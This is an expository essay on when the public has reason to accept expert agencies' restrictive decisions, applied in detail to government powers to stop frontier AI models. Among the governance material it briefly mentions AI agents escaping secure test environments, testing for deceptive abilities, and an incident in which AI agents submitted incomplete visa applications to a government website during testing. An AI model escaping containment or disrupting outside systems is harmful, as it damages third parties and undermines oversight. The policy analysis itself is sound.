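# Public legitimacy of expert agencies' restrictive decisions about technologies the public does not understand

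## What legitimacy means, and why restrictions strain it

Modern governments leave many technical decisions to expert agencies, which are public bodies where appointed specialists make binding or influential decisions under powers given to them by elected politicians. Examples include medicines regulators, aviation authorities and central banks. Much of their work allows things, such as the sale of a drug or the flight of an aircraft. Sometimes they make a restrictive decision, which forbids, suspends, delays or limits something that people or firms would otherwise do, and they often base it on evidence that hardly anyone outside the field can check. The problem of legitimacy is whether the public has good reason to accept such a decision, and whether it does accept it. Governments now face this problem with artificial intelligence too. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's models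 offline.

Suppose a medicines regulator withdraws a common painkiller used by two million people (the figures here are invented). The regulator's statisticians have found from hospital records that the drug causes one extra heart attack a year for every 5,000 users, or 400 a year. No user could have noticed this. A family doctor with 40 patients on the drug would see one extra case in 125 years, and could not tell it from the heart attacks that happen anyway. The manufacturer loses a product. A woman who had tried four other painkillers loses the one that worked, and has to take the word of people she did not elect about a risk she cannot see.

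### The right to decide, and the belief in that right

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Polls are meant to measure sociological, or perceived, legitimacy, but they can't settle whether an institution has the right to rule, which depends on reasons. Buchanan and Keohane point out that disputes over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are typically about whether it has that right, not about who believes it does. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A regulator that hides its mistakes may poll well until someone discovers them, and one that acts on sound evidence and within its powers may be widely loathed.

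The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) gives the sociologist Max Weber as the main source of the purely descriptive use of the term, in which a regime is legitimate if its subjects have a certain faith in it. The political theorist David Beetham objected that this leaves out people's views about what would justify power. He held that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of what people believe, which is a stricter test than whether they believe in it. Beetham's version suits expert agencies fairly well. Few people have an opinion on heart attack statistics, but many have a firm view on whether an official may own shares in a company whose competitor he is about to shut down, and an agency's conduct can be judged by that standard.

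The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose view the same entry sets out, explains why a person might have reason to defer to a judgement she cannot check. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is justified if she is likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, by following its directives than by working things out alone. The patient already has reason to avoid a heart attack. If the regulator, with its millions of records, judges the danger better than she can, its order replaces her own calculation instead of becoming one more factor in it.

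Raz gives one of the best accounts of why experts may decide, but it leaves two gaps. First, it makes authority depend on the agency being the better judge, and the people who most need a better judge are the least able to recognise one. Second, the regulator's expertise covers the size of the risk, but not how much risk is worth accepting for relief from ten years of pain. The person in pain may well be the better judge of that, so the regulator needs some other ground for overruling her.

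Legitimacy also differs from trust, popularity and compliance, and Buchanan and Keohane supply a useful test. Someone who accepts an institution's authority has a content-independent reason to comply, meaning one that holds whatever she thinks of the particular rule. A club member has such a reason if she agreed to the rules when she joined. Popularity fails this test because it depends on the content of decisions. Trust is an expectation that the agency is competent and honest, and a person can trust a regulator's chemistry while denying that it has the right to decide what adults may take. Compliance is only behaviour, which can have other causes. Most people keep to their side of the road out of self-interest, and patients comply with the withdrawal of a painkiller because they can no longer get it.

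An agency can therefore be legitimate even when it is wrong. Buchanan and Keohane think one of the main uses of the idea is to let people call an institution legitimate but flawed, meaning that its critics should try to reform it rather than get rid of it. The corresponding attitude toward a single ruling is decision acceptance, a willingness to go along with the ruling even when one dislikes it.

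### Where legitimacy comes from

Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, distinguishes two sources of democratic legitimacy: input legitimacy, which comes from the public's part in making the rules, chiefly through elections, and output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the public's problems. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, links these to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". In his account, people should obey laws that express their own will (input) and a government that can deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot (output).

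Expert agencies have little input legitimacy by design, because voters do not elect the experts who run them. What they have comes from the legislature. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, explains that legislation sets an agency's purposes and the means it may use, and that ordinary legislation can reverse the agency's choices or end its independence if it stays in conflict with what political majorities care about. Bailey (2026), in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, speaking as governor of the Bank of England, likewise traces the Bank's authority to Parliament, which sets its objectives and can amend them. This gives agencies a practical reason to care what people believe. Patients cannot defy the withdrawal of a painkiller, but they can vote, and a legislature that hears from enough of them can take back the agency's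 power.

Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, the quality of what happens between the vote and the result, judged by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. She argues that good results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation for middling results, but a good procedure will not reconcile the public to a bad policy. An incompetent or corrupt procedure, however, discredits both the participation and the results. If a member of the panel that withdrew the painkiller turns out to have been on a competitor's payroll, the withdrawal looks bought, even if the hospital records are solid.

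Scharpf is stricter even about trade-offs between input and output legitimacy. In the 2003 paper, he argues that strength in one never fully makes up for weakness in the other. Schmidt's asymmetry is a theoretical argument about the EU, which she illustrates with cases. She did not set out to measure opinion, so applying the asymmetry to medicines regulators is only a plausible guess until someone tests it on them.

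Political scientists use another word, "support", for the attitudes that keep an institution going. *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (Easton, 1975) revisits Easton's earlier distinction between specific support, which is approval of what a body has just done, and diffuse support, which is a lasting willingness to let it decide. The woman who lost her painkiller gives the regulator no specific support, but she gives it diffuse support if she still thinks that somebody has to make these decisions and that the regulator is the right body to make them. An agency that restricts things depends largely on diffuse support.

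Specific and diffuse support are hard to tell apart in practice. Easton discusses a survey about the Iowa legislature and supposes that it had passed a bitterly unpopular law that people then ignored. Hostile answers would not necessarily have shown low diffuse support, because people can break one law and still want the legislature. Diffuse support can also change. Soon after Watergate, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrusting particular presidents to distrusting all presidents. That shift could destabilize a whole political system, even though the two attitudes differ by only a word or two in a questionnaire.

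### Why a restriction is harder to defend than a permission

Scharpf (2003) argues that legitimacy serves to get people to comply with policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily evade them. So how much legitimacy an institution needs depends on what it asks people to give up. Policies that impinge on life, liberty or property need stronger arguments than policies that leave everyone better off. For decades hardly anyone asked whether the European institutions were legitimate because, Scharpf argues, hardly anyone thought their policies affected important interests.

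Giandomenico Majone, a theorist of regulation, had gone further and argued that rules aimed at efficiency need no democratic backing, since they raise general welfare without hurting anyone significantly. Scharpf objects that opening state monopolies to competition may have helped consumers but also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Majone's premise is even harder to apply to restrictive decisions, which plainly have losers, who often know who they are the same day. The manufacturer can calculate its lost sales and the woman with the painkiller can tell her story on television, but the 400 people a year who avoid a heart attack because of the restriction will never know that it helped them.

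The losers are also better organised. Bailey draws on the economist Mancur Olson's point that concentrated interests press hard on public bodies, and he counts resisting them as part of a central bank's task. Banks complain that regulation has gone too far, while other critics complain that the regulator is too close to the banks, but he concedes that criticism from both sides does not show that the central bank is right.

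The timing of restrictions adds to the strain on legitimacy. *Financial Citizenship*, a book on the public standing of central banks, describes them as bodies that are supposed to restrain the economy when times are good, which by definition puts them out of step with prevailing opinion. Any agency that acts before harm occurs is in a similar position, because it has to impose restrictions when most people see the least reason for them.

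Drug regulation provides a real objection to this argument. When a regulator refuses a new drug, the patients it would have saved are as invisible as the heart attacks that never happened, whereas the victims of a bad approval can be identified and can sue. This may push regulators toward too much caution. The asymmetry that works against restrictions is strongest for things that people already use or expect to have by a certain date. Withdrawals and suspensions usually affect such things, as does an order that takes a working AI model offline, but a refusal to license something nobody has tried often does not.

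### A hypothetical: twenty delays

A hypothetical agency delays the release of a technology in 20 separate cases. Each delay costs 1 billion dollars in lost sales and lost use, and removes a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost 100 billion. We assume the cases are independent and that each delay gives engineers time to fix the fault, which eliminates the risk rather than postponing it.

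Each delay costs 1 billion dollars and saves 5 billion on average, because it averts a 5 percent chance of a 100 billion dollar disaster. Twenty delays cost 20 billion and save 100 billion on average, so the policy is a very good one. But 20 chances of 5 percent add up to one expected disaster, so about 19 of the 20 delays prevented nothing, and nobody can tell which one prevented a disaster, or whether any did. The chance that all 20 releases would have gone fine is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. More than a third of the time, an agency that did everything right will have spent 20 billion dollars without preventing a disaster.

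If the chance of disaster is instead 0.5 percent, each delay still costs 1 billion dollars but saves only half a billion on average. The 20 delays together cost 20 billion and save 10 billion, so the agency should have let all 20 releases go ahead. The policy breaks even when the chance of disaster is 1 percent.

| | Chance of disaster 5% | Chance of disaster 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 20 delays | $20 billion | $20 billion |
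| Expected loss averted | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected number of disasters averted | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that no delay averted anything | about 36% | about 90% |
| What an outsider sees | 20 delays, no disaster | 20 delays, no disaster |

Because the delays work in both cases, the record an outsider sees is equally probable in both and is no evidence of which case is real. The fact that nothing happened therefore doesn't support an official's conclusion that the agency was right or an executive's conclusion that the product was safe.

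The agency could learn something about the risk by allowing releases, but only by risking disasters. Twenty releases in a row without a disaster would have a 90 percent chance if the lower figure were right and a 36 percent chance if the true figure were 5 percent, so they would multiply the odds in favor of the lower figure by only about 2.5. Multiplying the odds by 20 would take about 65 uneventful releases in a row. If the true chance was 5 percent, 65 releases would cause an average of three disasters and more than 300 billion dollars of damage.

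Some agencies have more evidence to go on. The painkiller was already causing 400 heart attacks a year, so statisticians can look for a drop after its withdrawal. Such evidence exists for frequent, small harms but mostly not for rare, enormous ones. Even a long record may not settle an argument. *Financial Citizenship* cites a well-known finding that countries with more independent central banks have lower inflation, but also work by the economist Adam Posen, who concludes that low inflation produces the independence.

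Outsiders can examine how the agency arrived at its 5 percent: the tests it ran, who checked them, and how accurate the same people's forecasts have been where the results are visible. A restriction against a rare disaster has to rely on authorization and procedure more than most official acts do, because output legitimacy, usually the expert's best argument, is unavailable at the time. Schmidt's warning still holds, though. Good procedure gives people something to inspect when they cannot see the result, but it does not make the 0.5 percent policy sensible.

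This leaves an agency with several tasks, in rough order. It needs authority first, because an agency that discovers during an emergency that it has no clear power to stop something will look as if it is seizing that power. It also needs to know what people understand, want and fear, and polls can supply only part of that knowledge. It can then settle a procedure, including who gets a hearing and where the losers can appeal. It should consult before it decides, while the answers can still change the decision. Where it may have only hours to act, it has to consult before any particular case arises. Once it has decided, it should explain the decision. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, treats explanation as part of a bargain in which a central bank owes the public openness and accountability in return for a broad grant of authority. The agency needs to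 be candid about what it does not know and what it must keep secret. It should then correct its decision as evidence comes in, which may mean lifting the restriction or tightening it. Measuring public support comes last, since diffuse support can be seen only over a run of decisions, but the agency should take its first reading before it has restricted anything.

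## Getting the authority to restrict

Elected politicians delegate some decisions, such as how to assess metal fatigue in an aircraft wing, and keep others, such as the rate of income tax. The power to stop an AI model does not obviously belong in either group. Most of the theory about which decisions politicians may delegate comes from arguments about central banks.

### Why politicians tie their own hands

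The need for expertise does not fully explain why a minister would give an agency the authority to restrict, because a minister who knows nothing about heart attack statistics can hire statisticians, listen to them and sign the order herself. Giandomenico Majone, the theorist of regulation whom Scharpf criticised, used an idea from economics to explain why she might also give up the power to sign. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes a government that does not want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build the houses anyway, because they know the government will pay once families live there. The announcement was sensible, but it failed because the government kept the power to change its mind.

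Majone's remedy is to give the decision to somebody with no reason to change it. Legislators cannot bind the next legislature, and ministers care less about what happens after the next election. An official with a long fixed term is less affected by both problems. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Majone argues that a politician who delegates to save time wants an agent who thinks as she does, while one who delegates to make a promise believable wants a trustee who does not share her temptation to break it and whom she cannot easily overrule.

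This argument fits AI well. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer can spend 300 million dollars on safeguards that would get its next model through a safety test. If it skips them and the government enforces a six-month stop, it loses 3 billion. Skipping is cheaper on average whenever the chance of enforcement is below 10 percent. A minister four months from an election may not want to switch off a model with 50 million users. If the developer therefore puts the chance of enforcement at 5 percent, its expected loss from skipping is 150 million. If an agency head on a fixed term raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected loss is 2.4 billion, so the developer pays for the safeguards and no stop is needed.

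All this assumes that the test is good. If it leads to a mistaken stop, nobody will be able to talk the official out of it.

### Tucker's conditions

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts the commitment argument but does not think it is enough. Governments have trouble keeping promises about nearly everything, including taxes, yet few people want a committee of experts to set taxes. Tucker therefore argues that lawmakers should insulate an agency from daily politics only if they can specify a goal that outsiders can monitor, the public's preferences have settled, the agency's tools are likely to work, and a community of experts outside the agency can check how it uses them. The agency must also not have to make large choices about values or about who gets what, and the legislature must be able to oversee it.

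Even a central bank's critics can quickly check whether it has met its goal. The British government gives the Bank of England a target of 2 percent inflation, and the statistics office, not the Bank, measures inflation. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor has to write to the chancellor and explain why.

A law might require a hypothetical AI agency to stop any unsafe model, but there is no agreed measure of safety. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that frontier assessment has no settled science. Once models reach the top score on a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators publish results without stating how uncertain those results are, and a certificate issued in March may not hold after the developer changes the model in April. Outsiders also cannot judge the agency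 by its results, as the example of the twenty delays showed.

Lawmakers could write a narrower goal. They might require the agency to stop any model that lets untrained people complete a listed set of laboratory steps twice as often as they could with a search engine. Outsiders could rerun that trial and show if the agency was wrong. But the agency would have no power over dangers that nobody had thought to list, which may be the most important ones with a new technology.

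It is less clear whether the public's preferences are settled. Hardly anyone likes inflation, but people disagree about how much unemployment to accept to reduce it, and the US Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue both stable prices and high employment without saying how to trade one against the other. Similarly, hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle how many months of a useful product people should give up to reduce a risk whose size specialists dispute.

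Interest rate decisions also have many outside critics, because economists in universities, banks and newspapers can work from much the same data as the central bank. Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite situation in AI, where expertise has moved into private companies and outside testers see a model at the developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Many of the people best able to identify an AI agency's mistakes would work for the companies it regulates.

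The AI case looks weakest on who gains and who loses. A rise in interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers, but a later cut does the reverse, so the effects partly even out over the years. No similar cycle offsets the effects of a stop order. If an agency takes the leading model off the market for six months and a rival is three months behind, the rival may pick up most of the leader's customers, and officials will have moved billions of dollars from one set of shareholders to another. Small firms that built their products on the model may not survive the six months. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, a stop protects people whom criminals would have attacked with it but leaves exposed those who would have used it to repair their systems.

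The AI agency therefore has a strong claim to authority under the commitment argument but a weak one under most of Tucker's other conditions. One solution is to divide the decision between the legislature and the agency. The British Parliament did this for embryo research in 1990, when it set a 14-day limit in law and left a specialist authority to license projects within that limit. An AI statute could likewise specify the harms, the level of risk that triggers a stop and the longest time a stop may last, so that the agency would only have to measure the risk.

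MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October 2026 proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell. Congress would name the dangers, including cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents that escape from secure test environments, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US measurement agency, would write the standards. Naming the dangers is easier than deciding how much risk is too much. Unless Congress also sets that limit, the people who write the standards will have to.

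### The democratic objection

Central banks come closer than most agencies to meeting Tucker's conditions, but their critics still think they have too much power. Much of the dispute concerns quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates. The Bank of England's purchases reached 895 billion pounds. These purchases raise bond prices, and the sellers put some of the money into shares and other assets, which raises those prices too and makes existing owners richer. The Bank itself reported in *The Distributional Effects of Asset Purchases* (2012) that the richest 5 percent of households held about 40 percent of households' financial assets.

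The Bank defended the purchases by arguing that without them the recession would have been deeper and most people would have been worse off, including many who owned no shares. Bunn, Pugh and Yeates, in a 2018 Bank working paper on monetary easing between 2008 and 2014, estimated that households gained by broadly similar percentages but very different amounts of cash. If a household with 10,000 pounds and another with a million both gain 10 percent, the second is still 100 times as rich, so relative inequality has not changed, but the first has gained 1,000 pounds and the second 100,000. Critics and defenders can both cite the same estimates. Which comparison should matter is a question of values that statistics cannot settle, the kind that Tucker wants to keep away from unelected officials.

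*Making an Independent Bank of England Work Better* (2023), a report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, supported the Bank's independence but found a "democratic deficit" because the Bank's remit and powers had grown and Parliament's scrutiny had not kept up. It recommended a shorter list of duties and a parliamentary review every five years. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court complained that the European Central Bank had not shown that it weighed the economic side effects of its bond purchases.

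In *Financial Citizenship*, Annelise Riles criticizes central bankers for justifying their independence by saying that monetary policy is closer to science than to politics. In a crisis, as in 2008, the Federal Reserve works closely with the Treasury, as it probably has to. People who believed the official story then feel betrayed, and politicians exploit the contradiction. Riles blames the damage on the claim to be above politics, since insiders always knew that the work involved politics.

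Riles also takes seriously a complaint about who the experts are. Senator Bernie Sanders objected to bank executives sitting on the boards of the regional Federal Reserve banks and said that nobody would tolerate the head of Exxon Mobil running the Environmental Protection Agency. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, rejected congressional approval as unworkable, but he called it indefensible that a Goldman Sachs board member had been the "public interest" chairman of the New York Fed's board in 2008. Riles writes that Fed officials responded to the proposals for reform but mostly avoided this point.

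Bailey replies with the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between citizens' competing interests, which democracy exists to sort out, and goods that are valuable to everyone because everyone shares them. He counts stable money among the shared goods. He concedes that interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently, and that the usual answer, that the shared good outweighs the uneven effects, can lead back to the worry about organised financial interests. In the end he relies on Parliament's grant of authority and on its Treasury Committee, which questions the Bank's officials.

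Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, which shows who authorized the Bank more clearly than what they authorized. Few members can have imagined then that the Bank would buy 895 billion pounds of bonds. Ministers later approved the purchases and agreed that taxpayers would bear any losses. That approval helps the Bank's claim to authority, but it also makes the purchases look less like a neutral technical decision. An AI agency would have the same difficulty if it used an old power in a way legislators had not expected.

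Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, defends central bank independence on narrower grounds in a lecture published by the Brookings Institution. He argues that central banks should keep to their legal goals, achieve them, and explain themselves to legislators and the public. He blames the Fed for part of its own trouble because it presented its 2020 framework partly as a way to help disadvantaged groups of workers, which risked stretching its narrow mandate. In his view, the framework also contributed to the Fed's late response to inflation in 2021.

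Even Kohn, a committed defender of central banks, gives little support to the idea that an agency with the power to stop AI models should have a central bank's independence. He says the Fed's independence does not extend to its regulatory work, because regulation is "more inherently political", and an order to stop an AI model is regulation. He also calls competence the strongest defence of independence, but an agency that prevents rare disasters can seldom show its successes.

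### The Supreme Court on firing agency heads

In the United States the argument is now partly about constitutional law. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about officials President Trump had tried to dismiss. One of the officials was Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed the president to remove commissioners only "for cause", meaning for some fault and not for disagreeing over policy. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court struck down that protection by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

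Chief Justice John Roberts gave a democratic reason for the ruling. "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him," he wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026). Only then, he argued, can they answer to the president, and the president to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that neither the people, Congress nor the Constitution had given the president so much power. Roberts's reasoning partly resembles the objection to central banks. A voter who hates a stop order can vote against a president but not against a commissioner with a fixed term.

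The other official was Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, whom Trump tried to remove over allegations of mortgage fraud from before she took office. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court upheld Fed governors' protection against removal without cause by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says that the majority relied on history, seeing the Fed as a descendant of the national bank chartered by the first Congress, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer before removing her, though a written exchange may be enough. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were sufficient cause.

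The exception is narrow, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how much executive power the Fed may use while the president cannot freely remove its governors.

The Congressional Research Service thinks the Court may look for founding-era precedents before it allows other exceptions to the president's power to dismiss agency heads. Such precedents exist for banks but not for software inspection. Congress could still create an AI commission with experts from both parties and seven-year terms, but the president could very probably dismiss them just before they stopped a model. That mostly removes Majone's independent trustee from federal law. In the example with the 300 million dollars of safeguards, the developer would have to estimate what the president wants, whoever heads the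 agency.

Congress has other ways to make a stop believable. It could require the agency to act when a model fails a named test and to publish the results by a set date, and let courts enforce both duties. It might also give the testing to a separate body. According to an extract of the opinion in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, Congress may have independent agencies that assist it with its functions, but it "may not foist those agencies upon the President". A testing office that reported to Congress and gave no orders might therefore keep its independence, although no court has ruled on one. The president could still fire the officials who acted on its findings at will.

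### Who can stop a model in December 2026

The powers that governments already have are a patchwork, and only the European Union has one that lawmakers designed for general-purpose AI models.

| Body | Source of authority | What it can do about a model | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024 | Demand documents, test the model and, through the European Commission, require its restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission |
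| CAISI | Agreements with developers | Test, advise and help write standards; no power to stop a release | US Commerce Department |
| UK AISI | Agreements with developers | Test and publish findings; no power to stop a release | UK science and technology ministry |
| US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence to export controlled technology or release it to foreign nationals | US president |
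| FTC | FTC Act of 1914 | Act against unfair or deceptive practices, sometimes with limits on a product | Commissioners whom the president can dismiss |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | Coordinate agencies and recommend policy | US president |

The EU gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its demands up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in court. But the AI Office is a department of the Commission and lacks the kind of independence Tucker has in mind. Its orders also cover only the European market.

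CAISI and UK AISI, the US and British government bodies that test frontier AI models, have much of the relevant expertise but no compulsory power. The US administration chose not to add that power in June 2026, when the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

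The Commerce Department has compulsory power over exports, but Congress designed it for another purpose, to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Letting a foreign national inside the United States have such technology can count as an export. If officials treated access to a model this way, a company that could not tell which of its users were foreign might have to withdraw the model from everyone. This would be an unconventional use of export law with few procedural safeguards, since the 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the usual duties to consult the public and from the usual route to judicial review.

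The FTC's general powers may be broader than they seem. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. But consumer law is better suited to broken promises than to dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

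The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, consists mostly of promises. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee both. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn these commitments into law. Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the Accord, and Trump called it "morally binding".

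On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates for the Accord, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the company would still decide whether to withhold it. However, a company that falsely told customers it was following the Accord might give the FTC a case for deception.

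The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October, has less power than its name suggests. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and Ferguson is a vice chair. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and has 120 days to produce a report, which is due in February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes it telling AI companies to report incidents.

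Clayton says Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). His example was an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. The government immediately told the company to help the affected bodies repair their systems, he said, and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. But police officers enforce existing laws. A presidential task force can press companies and coordinate agencies that have legal powers, but it cannot give itself the power to stop a model.

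Only Congress can properly give an agency the authority to restrict a technology, and the votes are hard to get. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. A bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which he thinks is probably possible with Republican help. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

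### A regulator that the industry pays for

A different proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join it and pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States.

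Days later a Bloomberg story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reported the Trump administration was weighing an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the plan. Technology leaders had complained that the government's recent steps to slow the release of advanced models were arbitrary, according to *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

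The complaint supports the plan, because a company can prepare for a 30-day test with published criteria but not for a sudden order from officials. A body outside the civil service could also pay engineers closer to what AI companies pay. And the testers would see models before release, when a delay doesn't take away a product people already use.

The objection to the plan is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan to credit ratings before 2008, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, a model that lost the public's trust in the financial crisis. The comparison is slightly unfair to FINRA, because an issuer that disliked its rating could try another agency, while a broker has no alternative to FINRA. But in the plan's voluntary phase, an AI developer could withdraw both its money and its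 models, which would be worse than switching agencies.

FINRA's rules give public governors a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since the public governors can have shifting conflicts of interest too. Companies that capture a regulator can also use it against rivals. For example, the largest companies could help write a test that costs, say, 50 million dollars to pass, which they can afford but a start-up cannot. Ferguson has warned about companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

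Nguyen and colleagues would keep a shared body but change how it is funded. Companies would not fund the writing of standards, but they would pay for shared testing equipment under multi-year contracts that tie their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones. Independent institutions would run the tests, and allied governments and public interest groups would have seats. This addresses much of the funding problem but less of the staffing problem, because most specialists would still come from the companies and might hope to return. They also want a separate career path for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest, but these would take years to have much effect.

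Such a body also could not easily stop a model on its own authority. In a 2024 case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably may not expel a member before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI version would presumably need the same review before it shut a company out of the market, and the SEC's commissioners now have no more protection from dismissal than Slaughter had. By October Bessent was calling on the industry to police itself, according to *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* in The Straits Times. The December White House meeting dealt with the Accord, which asks each company to choose its own auditor and so has the same weakness as the credit ratings.

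## Finding out what people know, want and trust

An agency can have the legal power to stop a technology without knowing how people will react if it does. Officials who meet opposition often assume that people lack information and will stop objecting once they have more, a view social scientists call the knowledge-deficit model. An agency that believes this will put its effort into teaching the public. If the model is wrong, the teaching will change few minds, and the agency may never learn what people object to.

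### Does knowing more bring support?

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, examined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Pollsters tested people on textbook science, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and asked what they thought of science in general or of a particular technology. After adjusting for age, sex and education, Allum and colleagues found that people who knew more were slightly more favourable. People who scored one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher on knowledge were, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable.

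That is very little. If attitudes to a technology ran from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, someone at the bottom of the best-informed sixth of the public would be about 1.6 points more favourable than someone in the middle. Lessons might not produce even that difference, because people who already like science may learn more of it. Allum and colleagues deliberately make no claim about cause.

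The link between knowledge and attitudes also depends on the subject. It was 0.14 for general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole, about zero for genetically modified (GM) food, and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of genetics predicted views on GM food somewhat better, at about 0.07 when their estimates are added together. Earlier British research that they review found that better-informed people were less favourable to morally contentious work such as embryo research. Another study found that the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of agricultural biotechnology were both knowledgeable. Learning more may strengthen people's opinions without making them more favourable.

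Some evidence still supports the model. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one of 144 countries. A link this widespread is unlikely to be an accident, but it is too weak to justify basing a communications policy on it.

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach and colleagues, 2019) seems to offer the deficit model more support. The study asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions about science. Stronger opponents scored lower but rated their own understanding higher. The pattern also appeared for gene therapy, but not for climate change, where political loyalty may outweigh the effect of knowledge.

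About nine in ten respondents opposed GM food at least a little, so the extreme opponents account for only part of the opposition. An official could therefore be wrong to conclude that opponents simply don't know what they are talking about. The extreme opponents are also the hardest people to teach, since they think they already understand the subject.

Most of this research concerns technologies that experts consider safe and the public doubts. With a restrictive decision, experts often see a danger in a product the public wants. If knowledge of science makes people slightly more favorable toward technology, teaching them how AI works might make them slightly less willing to see a model stopped. AI experts are more favorable toward AI than the public is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, in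 which 73 percent of the experts but only 23 percent of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. The experts know more, but they also earn their living from AI, and many presumably chose the field because they believed in it.

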